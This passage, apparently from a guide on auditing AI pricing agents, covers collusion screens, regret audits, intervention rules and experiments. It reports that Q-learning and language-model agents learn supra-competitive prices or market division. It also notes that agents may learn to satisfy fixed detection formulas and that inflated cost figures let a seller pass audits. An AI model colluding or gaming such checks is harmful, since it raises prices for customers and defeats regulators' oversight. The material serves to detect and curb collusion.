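How quickly the agent passes on cost changes also matters. If it passes on increases within a day but takes a month to pass on decreases, it earns a higher margin in the meantime. An innocent explanation is that the firm is still selling stock it bought at the old, higher cost.

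A third screen compares the variance of prices with the variance of costs. If prices hardly move while costs and demand change, the agent may have stopped looking for better ones, as Lee's Gemini and Claude agents did after about 30 periods. But a firm may also hold prices steady because its customers dislike frequent changes. The screen can also miss high prices, since some Q-learners keep prices high while cycling between several of them.

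The firm can also measure how often and how quickly its agent follows a rival's price cuts and increases. A fast response to a cut can be a sign of either retaliation or ordinary competition. Brown and MacKay's *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* argues that fast automated pricing can also support high prices without any traditional collusive strategy. In their model, all firms can obtain higher prices if just one adopts faster technology.

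### What a break looked like at German petrol stations

German petrol stations must report every price change in real time, so economists could watch a whole market as stations adopted pricing software. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) studied about 16,000 stations from 2016 to 2018. They didn't know which stations had bought software, so they looked for abrupt changes in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how soon after a rival's change. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these three measures had their sharpest break within four weeks of each other.

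This method identified 3,323 adopters. More than half of the breaks came in the spring or summer of 2017, when the software became widely available. Stations with a break in the number of price changes went from six changes a day to nine. At stations with a break in response times, those times fell from 64 minutes to 54. The typical size of a price change rose only slightly, from 2.7 to 2.9 cents.

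The average adopter's margin rose by 0.8 cents per litre, or about 9 percent. Stations with no competitor in their postcode saw no significant change. In postcodes with two stations, margins rose by 3.2 cents, or 38 percent, if both adopted the software, and did not change if only one did. This suggests that the software weakened competition, since better forecasting alone should also have raised margins at stations without competitors.

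Margins rose slowly after both stations had adopted. They were 0.6 cents higher in the first six months, 1.2 cents higher in the next six, and 3.9 cents higher after that. Only the last figure is statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

Assad and colleagues also found that once two rival stations had both adopted algorithmic pricing, each became about 18 percentage points more likely to respond to the other's price cut within five minutes, with no similar change for price increases. In markets without adopters, the station that was usually more expensive undercut the cheaper one on about a tenth of days, but this almost stopped after both adopted. The faster response is partly a result of the method, because the study used response time to help identify adopters, but that doesn't explain why only the response to cuts became more likely.

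The exact size of the effect is uncertain because only about 100 postcodes had two adopters. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 3.2 cents runs from roughly 0.8 to 5.6 cents. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), which summarizes the study's final version, reports similar results using four markers. Two of them track how strongly prices respond to crude oil and to local weather. Margins rose by about 15 percent on average, and by almost 40 percent in markets of two or three stations where every station had adopted. The published paper (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) likewise finds that margins in these small markets rose only if every station adopted.

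A single station owner would probably have missed the increase in margins. Margins changed little in the first months after the owner bought the software, and the later increase depended on whether the competitor had also adopted it, which the owner might not have known. The average effect of 0.8 cents was also small compared with the standard deviation of monthly margins across stations and months, which was 3.2 cents.

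Even with data on every station, a simple comparison of adopters and non-adopters showed a negligible effect. The two groups differed in many ways, including how much competition they faced. The economists found the effect only when they predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's other stations that had adopted. They used that share because a brand's decision should not depend on conditions at one station.

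A firm knows when it started using its own pricing agent. A chain can introduce the agent in some outlets first, ideally chosen at random, and compare margins at those outlets with margins at the rest for well over a year. It should also record when each local competitor starts to change prices more often, because the effect of its own agent on prices may change at that point.

### Calibrated regret

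None of these screens shows that a particular price was too high. A regret audit addresses this by testing whether the seller could have earned more against the prices its rivals actually charged. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) designed a regret audit that doesn't require the Nash price, the rivals' costs or the agent's code.

In the standard duopoly, for example, a seller that holds its price at 1.90 earns 0.337 per period if its rival also charges 1.90. At about 1.65 it would have earned 0.403, so its regret is 0.066 per period. If both firms charge the Nash price, neither could earn more by charging a different price, so the regret is zero.

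Calibrated regret, which is another name for internal regret, adds up the best such gain for each price the seller charged:

$$R = \sum_{p}\,\max_{p'}\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t:\,p_t=p}\big[(p'-c)\,x_t(p') - (p-c)\,x_t(p)\big]$$

Here $T$ is the number of periods, $c$ is the unit cost and $x_t(p)$ is the quantity the seller would have sold in period $t$ at price $p$. If both firms charge 1.90 from Monday to Friday and the Nash price at weekends, the weekday price has a regret of 0.066 and the weekend price has none. Calibrated regret is therefore five sevenths of 0.066, or 0.047.

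Separating the prices lets sellers use what they know about demand. Hotels in a business district can all charge more during the week and still pass the audit, as long as each rate is the most profitable one given the others' rates. Separating the prices also catches sellers that misuse such knowledge. In an example by Hartline and colleagues, one seller can recognise buyers who won't pay much, and charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same price as its rival. This seller would pass a test of external regret, because no single price would have earned it more. But it would have earned more by charging 0.60 each time it charged 0.66, which calibrated regret detects.

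### The transcript, and why prices must vary at random

$x_t(p')$ is hard to estimate because it describes sales at a price the seller didn't charge. If the agent always charges 1.90, its records contain nothing about sales at 1.65. If it charges 1.65 only when business is slow, the records make the lower price look worse than it is. The audit therefore needs an agent that sometimes picks a price at random and records how likely it was to pick each price.

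For every period, the seller's transcript must contain the probability of each permitted price, the price it posted and the quantity it sold. Hartline and colleagues suggest that sellers could use cryptography to prove that they really drew their prices with the stated probabilities. The auditor then proceeds as follows:

1. For the price the agent posted, divide the quantity sold by the probability of that price. Enter zero for every other price. If the agent posts 1.65 in 2 percent of periods and sells 0.62 units each time, the entry is 31 in those periods and zero in the rest, which averages out to 0.62.
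2. For each price the agent used, calculate the average gain from replacing it with each alternative.
3. Pick the best replacement for each price and add up the gains.
4. Repeat the calculation for every unit cost the seller could plausibly have, and keep the lowest total.
5. Add a margin of error, which grows if the agent seldom tried some of the prices. The seller passes if the result is no more than twice the target regret $r$.

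The audit's margin of error puts the burden of proof on the seller. An agent that experiments too little fails the audit even if its prices are competitive, because its record has too little evidence to show that they are.

With enough data, a seller whose true regret is at most $r$ passes with probability $1-\alpha$, and one whose regret is at least $2r$ at every plausible cost fails with the same probability. In between, the result could go either way. The number of periods that guarantees this is

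$$T = 2\ln\!\left(\frac{2k^2}{\alpha}\right)\left(\frac{k\,\bar{p}}{r}\right)^2\left(\frac{1}{\underline{\pi}}+1\right)^2$$

for $k$ permitted prices, a highest price $\bar{p}$ and a probability of at least $\underline{\pi}$ for each price.

Almost no firm could run an agent long enough to get the guarantee. The formula requires about 180 billion periods for the usual grid of 15 prices up to 1.97, with a 1 percent chance of each price, 95 percent confidence and a target of 0.03, so that a regret of 0.066 would count as a failure. An agent that set a new price every second would need more than 5,000 years.

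The formula gives a large number because it covers every pair of prices and allows demand to change in any way from one period to the next. If demand is stable, a firm needs far less data to compare only 1.90 with 1.65, which it can do by posting each price at random times. With about 530 potential customers at each price, it has an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference of 0.066 at the 5 percent significance level. This comparison lacks the formal guarantee, but an ordinary shop could do it within weeks.

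An audit can be worthless if the firm skips the experiments and takes the missing sales figures from the agent's own demand model. In *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, each firm charges the price that maximizes profit under its faulty model, so an audit based on that model would always find zero regret. In the two-seller example with a monopoly price of 1.00, each firm earns 0.50 at that price but could earn 0.5625 by cutting its price to 0.75. Experiments with random prices would reveal this missed 12.5 percent gain.

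### The profit lost to price experiments

Hartline and colleagues show how to add the random prices to an existing algorithm. The agent draws a price at random from the whole grid in a small share of periods and prices as usual in the rest. If the grid has 15 prices and each is drawn this way in 1 percent of periods, that share is 15 percent.

In the standard duopoly, when the rival charges the Nash price, a price drawn at random from this grid earns about 20 percent less than the Nash price would. The experiments therefore cost about 3 percent of profit overall. Lowering each probability to one in a thousand would reduce the cost to 0.3 percent, but the formula would require about 100 times as much data.

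If the agent is overcharging, some price experiments increase the seller's earnings. A seller stuck at 1.90, for example, earns more in each period when it tries 1.65. But if a rival retaliates, the seller can lose more in later periods than it gained from the low price.

### Pessimistic regret

Few firms would let an agent post every permitted price with some probability in every period. A shop may want to charge 2.99 and never 3.00, or know that certain prices would be foolish that day. Many agents also don't report probabilities. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops the requirement that every price have a chance of appearing.

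For prices the agent never tried, the method makes the assumption worst for the seller. Since customers don't buy more when a price rises, sales at an untried price can't exceed sales at the next lower price the agent tried. The auditor assumes the two are equal. If the agent tried no lower price, the auditor assumes every customer would have bought. Pessimistic regret is the highest regret consistent with the record under these assumptions.

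The method works well for the shop that charges 2.99. The auditor assumes that the shop would have sold just as much at 3.00, which adds at most one cent per unit sold to its regret. On the usual grid in the standard duopoly, skipping one price adds at most about 0.02 to a competitive seller's regret, unless the skipped price is the lowest one, about 1.43. In that case, the auditor assumes that every customer would have bought at that price, which adds roughly 0.2.

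Large gaps between the prices a seller has tried raise its pessimistic regret. If a seller always charges 1.90, the auditor has to assume that everyone would have bought at 1.89, which gives a pessimistic regret of about 0.55. A seller that always charged the Nash price would also fail the audit. The auditor would have to assume that it could have charged 1.97 without losing a customer, so its pessimistic regret exceeds 0.2. The seller no longer has to try every price, but it still has to try prices on both sides of its usual one.

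If the agent doesn't report its probabilities, the auditor can estimate them from how often the agent chose each price over a period. Hartline and colleagues prove that this works if the probabilities change slowly, as they do with multiplicative weights at a low learning rate. How to check this condition from the data is still an open question. A language model's probabilities can shift when a single sentence is added to its notes, so it is safer to have a separate program insert random prices with known probabilities.

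### How a high cost can excuse a high price

Because an outside auditor may not know the seller's unit cost, both versions of the audit use whichever cost in a plausible range makes the seller look best. A seller with a high enough cost has a good reason to charge 1.90. The table shows how a seller's regret changes with the cost the auditor accepts when the seller holds its price at 1.90 and its rival also charges 1.90.

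| Accepted unit cost | Most profitable price | Regret from charging 1.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (true cost) | 1.65 | 0.066 |
| 1.10 | 1.69 | 0.043 |
| 1.20 | 1.74 | 0.025 |
| 1.30 | 1.79 | 0.011 |
| 1.40 | 1.84 | 0.003 |
| 1.50 | 1.90 | 0.000 |

If the seller reports a unit cost of 1.50, its price looks exactly right. A smaller exaggeration may be enough. With a target of 0.03, only a regret of 0.06 or more is sure to count as too high, and if the audit accepts a cost of 1.05, the regret falls to 0.054.

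The loophole doesn't require a seller to lie about its cost. Hartline and colleagues ran 100 simulations, each a million periods long, of two Q-learners that were given their true costs of 0.10 and 0.20. The agents usually settled at prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the 0.50 and 0.55 of the most profitable competitive outcome. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost but 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.30. With a limit of 0.006, the seller would fail the audit if the auditor knew its true cost but pass if the auditor considered 0.30 plausible.

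A firm that audits its own agent can largely close this gap, because it knows its costs. It can also calculate what cost would justify the agent's prices. In the standard duopoly, that cost is $p - \mu/(1-q)$, which gives 1.50 for a seller charging 1.90. If the firm's accounts show a cost of 1.00, it has to explain a difference of 0.50 per unit.

For third-party pricing software, Hartline and colleagues suggest logging the cost the seller enters and requiring prices to be competitive for that cost. This check would have caught the Q-learners in the simulation, but not a seller that enters a false cost. The firm therefore also needs evidence that the cost is accurate, recorded before anyone knows the result of the audit.

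| Record | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|
| Probability of each price, price posted, quantity sold | Whether another price would have earned more |
| Unit cost given to the agent, with the invoices, fees and delivery charges behind it | Whether a high cost really explains a high price |
| Stock on hand and the forecast value of selling a unit later | Whether scarcity explains it |
| Rivals' public prices at the time | Whether the agent was following a cut or a rise |
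| Agent version, instructions and manual overrides | Which agent, or which person, set the price |

The unit cost should include only costs that change with the number of units sold. Rent and head-office salaries don't belong in it, because the firm pays them whatever price it charges, and adding them would make higher prices look justified. Opponents in a lawsuit may obtain these logs, so they need to be accurate when the firm creates them.

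### False alarms

Ordinary cost changes can distort the margin screen more than the regret audit. The audit assumes a constant cost, but profit changes so little near the best price that moderate cost changes barely affect the result. Suppose both firms' unit costs alternate between 1.00 and 1.20, and both always charge the Nash price for the current cost. An auditor who assumes a constant cost of 1.10 would find a regret of about 0.003. Because the error grows roughly with the square of the cost change, a firm with large cost swings should audit high-cost and low-cost periods separately.

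Scarce capacity makes prices harder to audit. A hotel may look as if it is passing up sales when it adds a shadow cost to its last rooms because it could sell them later. The 0.50 difference that exposed the seller at 1.90 could equally be the value of a room later in the week. Only a forecast made before the decision can distinguish that value from a passed-up sale, and the firm should compare such forecasts with what the rooms later sold for. If the forecasts are always too high, scarcity is a weak justification for the prices.

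Product differences cause false alarms mostly in the simple screens. A shop with loyal customers can charge a high margin with no regret, because a lower price would not bring in enough new customers to raise profit. The random prices let the auditor measure this loyalty directly instead of guessing $\mu$.

An agent that prices badly also fails the audit. Hartline and colleagues accept this because a firm that wants a profit has no good reason to use an algorithm that doesn't optimise. The failure is hardly a false alarm for the firm, since it is losing money either way.

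### Is low regret the same as not colluding?

The main argument for the definition is that any seller can meet it alone. A firm that charges the most profitable price against whatever its rivals are doing is competing, even if they aren't. Algorithms that achieve low calibrated regret already exist, so sellers can comply with the rule. If both sellers in the standard duopoly have low calibrated regret, prices must end up near the Nash price.

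A failed audit doesn't necessarily mean that the agent is colluding. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) discusses a seller that commits to a high price so that its rivals will raise their prices partway, which leaves all of them better off. From outside, this seller looks exactly like one that charges a high price out of ignorance. Neither is competitive, but people can reasonably disagree about whether the first is colluding, so Hartline defines competitive behaviour and leaves collusion undefined. A firm should likewise read a failed audit as showing that its agent passed up short-run profit, and use other evidence to find out why.

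Low regret at one firm doesn't make the market competitive either. If the rival keeps its price at 1.90, a seller that responds with 1.65 earns a profit of 0.403 and passes, although its price is well above the Nash price of 1.473. Only the rival would fail. A test of external regret would also catch this rival, because its price never changes, but Hartline and colleagues construct a market in which both sellers pass that test even though one leads the other's learning algorithm, which is of a common type, to prices above the competitive level.

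A more basic objection is that the audit ignores how rivals would react. It calculates regret with rivals' prices held fixed, so it counts 0.066 as lost profit even if a cut to 1.65 would start a price war and leave the seller worse off. Hartline and colleagues chose this deliberately, because they regard high prices that rest on expected reactions as collusive and see algorithms that learn to account for those reactions as a problem. The law generally allows a firm to consider how competitors will respond. The audit is therefore stricter than the law, and a firm that adopts it may have to give up some lawful profit.

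The audit also covers only what the agent did, not what it might do. Hartline and colleagues describe a seller that flips a coin to decide whether to run a collusive algorithm or a competitive one. The seller passes if the coin picks the competitive one, and Hartline and colleagues prove that no test based only on observable data could be used to judge the algorithm itself. A firm can learn more about its own agent by freezing a copy of the live version and repeating the forced price cuts and other tests from before release. Besides the bottleneck count, Eschenbaum and Meylahn propose counting the price pairs that lead directly to the pair where prices finally settle. This count is also strongly correlated with the profit index.

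## Intervention rules once an alarm is raised

An audit may show that an agent's margins have crept up, or that a lower price would have earned more, but the firm needs an intervention rule to act on those findings. It should write the rule before the first alarm, while nobody knows whose product it will affect. The rule states which signal the firm watches, what level counts as abnormal, how long the signal must stay at that level, what the firm then does, who may override that action, and when the agent returns to normal.

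### A worked example with 20,000 products

Suppose an agent reprices a retailer's 20,000 products every day, and a program checks each product once a week. The retailer could adopt this rule:

| Part of the rule | What the retailer decides |
|---|---|
| Signal | The product's weekly margin over unit cost, compared with its margin when it last passed an audit |
| Threshold | The increase that a correctly priced product exceeds in 1 percent of weeks |
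| Persistence | Three weeks in a row |
| First action | Stop the agent from learning, save its records and test a lower price at random times |
| Second action | If the lower price earns more, charge unit cost plus the last audited margin while staff fix the agent |
| Override | The product manager may cut the price at any time, but needs a compliance officer's approval to raise it |
| Return to normal | The repaired agent passes its pre-release tests, then goes four weeks without an alarm |

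An error rate of 1 percent produces about 200 false alarms a week, which take about 50 hours to review at 15 minutes each. If the agent is overcharging on 100 products and the program catches 80 percent of them in a given week, only 80 of that week's 280 alarms are genuine. Reviewers who find nothing wrong seven times out of ten may soon stop looking closely.

Waiting for three alarms in a row before reviewing a product helps, but less than it would if false alarms were independent from week to week. In that case, only one correctly priced product in a million would raise three in a row, but a toy craze or a late cost update can distort margins for weeks. If each false alarm has an even chance of recurring the next week, about 50 correctly priced products still raise a third alarm, along with about 51 of the overpriced ones. Half the reviews now find a real problem, but high prices last two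 weeks longer.

False alarms can also come all at once. If a supplier's cost file fails to load, thousands of margins may appear to jump on the same day. When the number of alarms is far above 200, the retailer should check its data before it freezes prices across much of its catalogue.

Instead of counting weeks, a firm can use a moving average. With the 25-period average and 0.2 threshold of Garra's expected-damages penalty, a single period at the monopoly price adds only 0.04, so one experimental price hardly matters. If the price jumps from the Nash level to the monopoly level and stays there, the average passes 0.2 in the sixth period. If the price jumps only halfway, the average passes 0.2 in the eleventh. The firm therefore reacts sooner to larger overcharges, and one normal week doesn't reset the average. A live retailer doesn't know its price index, but it can average its margins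 in the same way.

Repeated alarms should lead to stronger action. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, propose escalating sanctions for AI agents, including limits on how far ahead an agent plans or which shared memory and tools it can use. They warn that a developer could clear a sanctioned agent's record by slightly changing the agent and renaming it. A retailer can avoid this by keeping the alarm history with the product, so that a model update doesn't erase it. They also warn that overly aggressive sanctions can make agents too cautious. A pricing agent might, for example, stop raising prices when costs rise.

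### Freezing the agent

Freezing an agent's learning keeps it from getting worse and preserves the version that staff need to examine, but it doesn't lower prices. The Q-learners that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso studied still averaged a price index of 0.669 with learning switched off.

A brief manual price cut doesn't achieve much either. In tests that forced a price cut on these agents, prices took an average of 4.7 periods to return to their earlier pattern. If each period is a day, a manager who cuts a price on Monday and hands control back on Tuesday could see the old price again by the weekend.

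### Reverting to a cost-based price

Holding the price down for longer looks more promising. When the frozen agents faced a scripted rival that always charged the Nash price, their price index averaged 0.12 (a price of about 1.53). But the index was only 0.22 even against a rival that always charged the monopoly price, so most of the drop came from facing an unfamiliar rival.

A real firm doesn't know the Nash price, so its fallback price would be unit cost plus a fixed margin. The margin has to come from a period when prices were competitive. If the agent has been charging 1.90 for three months at a unit cost of 1, a fallback price based on the average margin from those months would also be 1.90.

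The fallback need not reduce profit at first. In the standard duopoly, a firm that drops its price to 1.473 while its rival stays at 1.925 earns 0.368 per period, compared with 0.338 when both charged 1.925. But a fixed margin doesn't adjust for changes in demand or the value of scarce stock. A grocer could probably tolerate this for a few weeks, but a hotel could sell its last rooms too cheaply within a day.

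### Retraining the agent or changing its partner

Pairing pricing agents with new partners lowers prices only temporarily if the agents keep learning. When Calvano and colleagues rematched their agents, the profit index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20 but then largely recovered, even with random exploration switched off. When they turned exploration back on, the index returned to its original level.

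How long a new partner delays recovery depends on how often prices change. If recovery takes 40,000 periods, an agent that reprices every minute recovers in four weeks, but one that reprices hourly takes four and a half years. A chain could rotate its agents between towns to break up established pairs, but the rotation would have to continue for as long as the agents keep learning.

Retraining from scratch with the same settings will probably fail too. Calvano and colleagues tried several sets of starting values for the agents' tables. The profit index was lowest when the values were set as if the rival would always charge the Nash price or would punish any price cut forever, but even then it stayed well above 0.70. With very high starting values and no random exploration, the agents learned to collude almost perfectly. A firm should therefore change whatever the tests identified as the cause,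 such as the planning horizon or the lack of estimates for untried prices, before retraining.

### Slower price changes

A firm could also limit its agent to one price change a week. A rival that cuts its price would then have longer to profit before the agent responds.

Longer waits between price changes have very little effect on incentives, however. A firm that discounts future profit by 10 percent a year would have to wait nearly ten years between price changes before its weight on the next period's profit fell to 0.4, the level at which cutting from the monopoly price becomes profitable. A Q-learner with a weight of 0.95 on the next period also applies that same weight however long the period lasts.

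Slower price changes delay relearning in calendar time, which matters for Q-learners that need tens of thousands of periods but less for language models, some of which settle within about 30. If only one firm slows down, prices may even rise, because this creates the difference in speed that raises prices in Brown and MacKay's model.

### A fallback that punishes rivals

Some intervention rules amount to retaliation against price cuts, even though they lower the firm's own price. Suppose a firm charges 1.925 and programs its agent to switch to a safe price of 1.473 whenever a rival cuts its price, then return to normal once the market recovers. A rival that cuts to 1.66 gains 0.074 in that period but earns at most 0.223 in the next, instead of 0.338. With a weight of 0.95 on the next period, the rival loses at least 0.109, which is more than it gained, so a single period at the safe price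 is enough to make the cut unprofitable.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso hand-coded almost exactly this rule to check that a Q-learner's table can represent a punishment strategy. Their program charged the Nash price whenever the rival's last price was below a threshold, and a high price otherwise. When a scripted rival cut its price for five periods, the program charged the Nash price for five periods and then returned to the high price.

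The condition for ending the fallback matters as much as the condition for starting it. A competing seller also responds to price cuts, but it doesn't go back to 1.925 when its rival does, because it would earn more at 1.66. The firm should therefore start the fallback based on its own margins or missed profit, fix its length in advance, and make the return depend on the agent's test results, without using a rival's price in either condition.

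It can be hard to tell from the size of a price response whether a live agent is retaliating. Banerjee (2026), in *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms*, trained pairs of neural-network agents that charged 1.646 on average in the standard duopoly. When a rival cut its price by 0.157 for five periods, the agents lowered theirs by 0.057. They also followed price increases. Banerjee reads the response to cuts as punishment, but a seller that maximised current profit would have lowered its price by about 0.068, which is more than the agents did. The stronger evidence of punishment is that a forced price cut lost the agents more in later periods than it gained them at first.

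### Whether human overrides lower prices

If a person takes over a product's pricing, whatever the agent learned about its rival should no longer affect the price. Calvano and colleagues note that economists regard tacit collusion between people as very hard to achieve, which suggests that a full handover would lower prices. However, they say they have no direct comparison between people and algorithms.

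Occasional overrides can raise the average price, because the manager chooses which prices to change. Suppose half of an agent's prices are 0.10 too high and half are 0.10 too low, so the average is right. A manager whose bonus depends on margins may correct only the low ones, which leaves the average 0.05 too high. That alone gives a price index of 0.11 in the standard duopoly.

The Atlantic City plaintiffs' claim that Cendyn discouraged overrides is weak evidence that most overrides were price cuts. A supplier that wanted high prices would discourage cuts, but a supplier that simply trusted its own forecasts would discourage overrides of any kind.

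To find out whether its managers' overrides tend to raise or lower prices, a firm can log the price the agent proposed, the price the manager chose and how long the change lasted, then weight the differences by sales. To learn whether the overrides improve profit, it can apply a random half of the requested changes and keep the agent's price for the rest. Until it has that evidence, making price increases harder to approve than cuts is a sensible precaution.

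### Rules enforced on every seller

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested a complete intervention system in January 2026, using language models in a Cournot market. Two firms each divided up to 100 units of output between the same two products. Following an earlier experiment by Lin and colleagues, the researchers looked for market division, in which each firm concentrates on one product and leaves the other to its rival.

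The experiment had three conditions. In the ungoverned condition, agents maximised profit. In the second, the prompt also prohibited collusion, market division and restricting output. In the third, a program outside the firms enforced published rules. Each condition had 90 runs across six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The enforced rules took the form of a graph, a fixed map of each firm's possible legal states and the permitted moves between them:

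1. A detection program checked for firms changing output in the same direction at once, output levels staying suspiciously similar, high concentration, and specialisation. It used fixed formulas and no language model.
2. A first violation moved a firm from active to warned, at no cost.
3. If the problem continued, the firm paid a fine of 35, 75 or 100 percent of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200.
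4. A firm that persisted could face suspension, with no production for several rounds.
5. Two clean rounds earned a credit that reduced the fine by one level, but only if concentration was low enough. Warnings and suspensions expired after a set time.

A second program carried out only the moves that the graph allowed and wrote each one to a log that nobody could edit. It also recorded a cryptographic fingerprint of the rules, so an auditor could check which version had applied. Every round, each agent read a notice with its own status, the other firm's status and advice on how to recover.

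The study rated collusion from 0 to 4. In the table, excess specialisation and concentration are 0 at the competitive level and 1 at twice that level.

| Average result | Ungoverned | Written prohibition | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collusion rating | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs rated 4 (severe) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs rated 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Excess specialisation of the more specialised firm | 1.37 | 1.25 | 0.27 |
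| Excess concentration | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

In Lin and colleagues' experiment, each firm could make one product for 40 and the other for 50. Given these costs and the experiment's demand, even competing firms would put about 64 percent of their output into the cheaper product. The excess specialisation in the table corresponds to shares of about 82 percent without rules, 81 percent with the prohibition and 67 percent with enforcement.

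Enforcement lowered the collusion rating in all six pairings. The prohibition had mixed effects, lowering the average rating for Grok-4 Fast from 3.20 to 2.40 but raising it for GPT-5 Mini from 2.93 to 3.60.

The threat of sanctions was rarely enough on its own. The program acted in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. It refused another 244 requests for suspension because the violations had not lasted long enough. Every run had some excess specialisation and concentration, although it was only mild in nearly half of them.

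The study is weaker evidence about prices. It fined firms for specialisation and concentration and then measured success by the same two quantities, so the agents may partly have learned to satisfy the formulas. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that fixed thresholds encourage this. The 16 percent fall in profit doesn't show whether the agents competed more, since it reflects fines as well as competition. The notices also repeatedly told firms to diversify, and the comparison can't separate the effect of that advice from the effect of the fines.

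In the study, a sanction deters collusion when its probability times its cost is at least the gain from colluding. In the standard duopoly, moving from the Nash price to the monopoly price raises each firm's profit by 0.115 per period. If the program catches a firm in one period out of five, the sanction must cost the firm at least 0.575, or about 1.7 periods of monopoly profit.

A single firm could run much of this system on its own agent. It can publish the permitted states to its staff, check prices with fixed formulas, keep a log that nobody can edit, and set conditions for recovery. It can replace suspension with the cost-based fallback and fines with a penalty in the agent's reward.

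The firm can't fine or suspend a rival, and it usually can't see a rival's output, which the concentration measure needs. Fines, suspensions and the concentration measure therefore require an authority over all sellers. Competitors should not try to replace that authority by sharing their agents' status with each other, because cartels work by jointly monitoring prices and punishing sellers that deviate.

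### Adding a seller or changing the marketplace

Some of the strongest interventions change the market itself. Garra expanded the standard duopoly with a third seller that charged a random price between 1.43 and 1.52 each period. This lowered the Nash price for the two language-model agents to 1.389 and their joint monopoly price to 1.563. The agents charged 1.325 under the wording that had led to 1.73 without the third seller, and 1.290 under the milder wording. All 14 runs ended below the new Nash price.

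About a fifth of the drop from 1.73 to 1.325 matches the fall in the Nash price, which any extra competitor would cause. The rest took the agents' prices below the competitive level, and Garra cautions that this may reflect excessive pressure rather than a clean return to competition. Adding a competitor had less effect on Q-learners. When Calvano and colleagues added a seller that entered and left at random and was present half the time, the profit index fell only to just under 0.60.

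A firm can't create an independent competitor for itself. It could launch a second brand, but it would own both and would lose some of its own sales whenever one undercut the other.

Marketplaces can reward sellers who cut prices by showing them to more customers. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023) studied such rules in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*. In theory, even simple rules can help customers when very patient sellers are trying to collude. In simulations with learning agents, they found that the gains may require rules that take past behaviour into account and treat sellers differently. Such rules keep the agents from taking turns to serve the market and splitting the profit.

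Brero, Lepore and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms*, trained a marketplace's learning program to hide any seller whose price exceeded a threshold. This benefited customers more than Johnson and colleagues' rules, which showed only one seller at a time. The reported benefit is what customers would get if both sellers charged about 1.24, well below the Nash price of 1.473. Each seller would earn about half its Nash profit at that price, so sellers have little reason to ask for such a rule.

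A fixed threshold failed completely when costs rose. Brero and colleagues trained the program with a unit cost of 1 and then raised the cost to 1.38 and 1.67. No seller could profitably price below the old threshold, so customers had nothing to buy. A threshold that varied with current prices worked much better once the researchers had included random prices in its training. A firm that sets an alarm on its own agent's price should tie the alarm threshold to current unit cost.

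Banerjee proposes protecting the seller that cuts its price. An operator collects buyers' commitments to buy at a low price and gives them to the lowest-priced seller willing to serve them. That seller keeps those customers for a while even if its rival retaliates. This reduced the neural-network agents' average price from 11.75 to 6.23 percent above the Nash price.

Banerjee's operator could be a marketplace or an independent buyers' group. A seller with regular customers could try something similar by signing fixed-price contracts before it cuts its public price, although Banerjee didn't test this.

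## What safeguards cost, and what happens when only one firm adopts them

Most safeguards lower the price a firm's agent charges, so a firm that adopts one may lose profit in addition to paying to implement it. How much profit it loses depends largely on how its rival responds.

### When one firm moves first

Suppose both firms in the standard duopoly charge the monopoly price, and firm A installs a safeguard that makes its agent switch immediately to the Nash price.

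| Stage | A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the safeguard | 1.925 | 1.925 | 0.338 | 0.338 |
| B has not yet responded | 1.473 | 1.925 | 0.368 | 0.118 |
| B has responded | 1.473 | 1.473 | 0.223 | 0.223 |

At first, the safeguard raises A's profit by 9 percent, because A takes many of B's customers, and B loses nearly two thirds of its profit. B's best response is to charge 1.473 as well, which leaves A with 34 percent less profit than it started with. The profit A lost was supra-competitive, and A sells no less efficiently than before.

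The early gain rarely makes up for the later loss. A gains 0.030 per period until B responds and loses 0.115 per period from then on. If A values profit in each period at 95 percent of the same profit one period earlier, it breaks even only if B takes at least 31 periods to respond. If A discounts future profit by 10 percent a year, B would have to keep its price unchanged for about 16 years for A to break even.

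A safeguard costs firms much less if their agents were pricing badly without it. Keppo and colleagues' patient GPT-5-mini agents charged 2.31 on average. When two firms both charge that price, each earns 0.240, only 8 percent more than at the Nash price. If one firm alone cut its price to about 1.76, it would more than double its profit until its rival followed.

### Markets where only some agents have a safeguard

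*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* tested partial adoption by steering the internal activity of only some of the agents in a market. It varied the steering from strongly competitive to strongly collusive and measured how closely market averages followed it.

| Agents steered | Correlation with average price | Correlation with profit index |
|---|---|---|
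| 1 of 2 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| 2 of 2 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 1 of 3 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

The results are statistically significant except when only one of three agents is steered. That exception is weak evidence that a single safeguard fails in a larger market, because the correlations were calculated from only seven steering strengths. With so few points, a correlation must exceed about 0.75 to be significant.

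The correlations in the other rows show how closely prices follow the steering, but a firm needs to know how far prices move. The paper also gives only market averages, so a firm can't tell what the steered seller earned.

Experiments by Keppo and colleagues allow a rough estimate of what a firm loses by adopting a safeguard alone. Two patient DeepSeek agents would each earn about 0.327 at their average price of 1.80. Shortening one agent's horizon reduced its owner's profit by about 9 percent from that level in a typical run, and the rival's by about 19 percent. Profits fell to the Nash level only when both agents were short-sighted, so the first firm to adopt this safeguard lost little, and most of its potential loss came when the second firm followed. These figures come from one small model.

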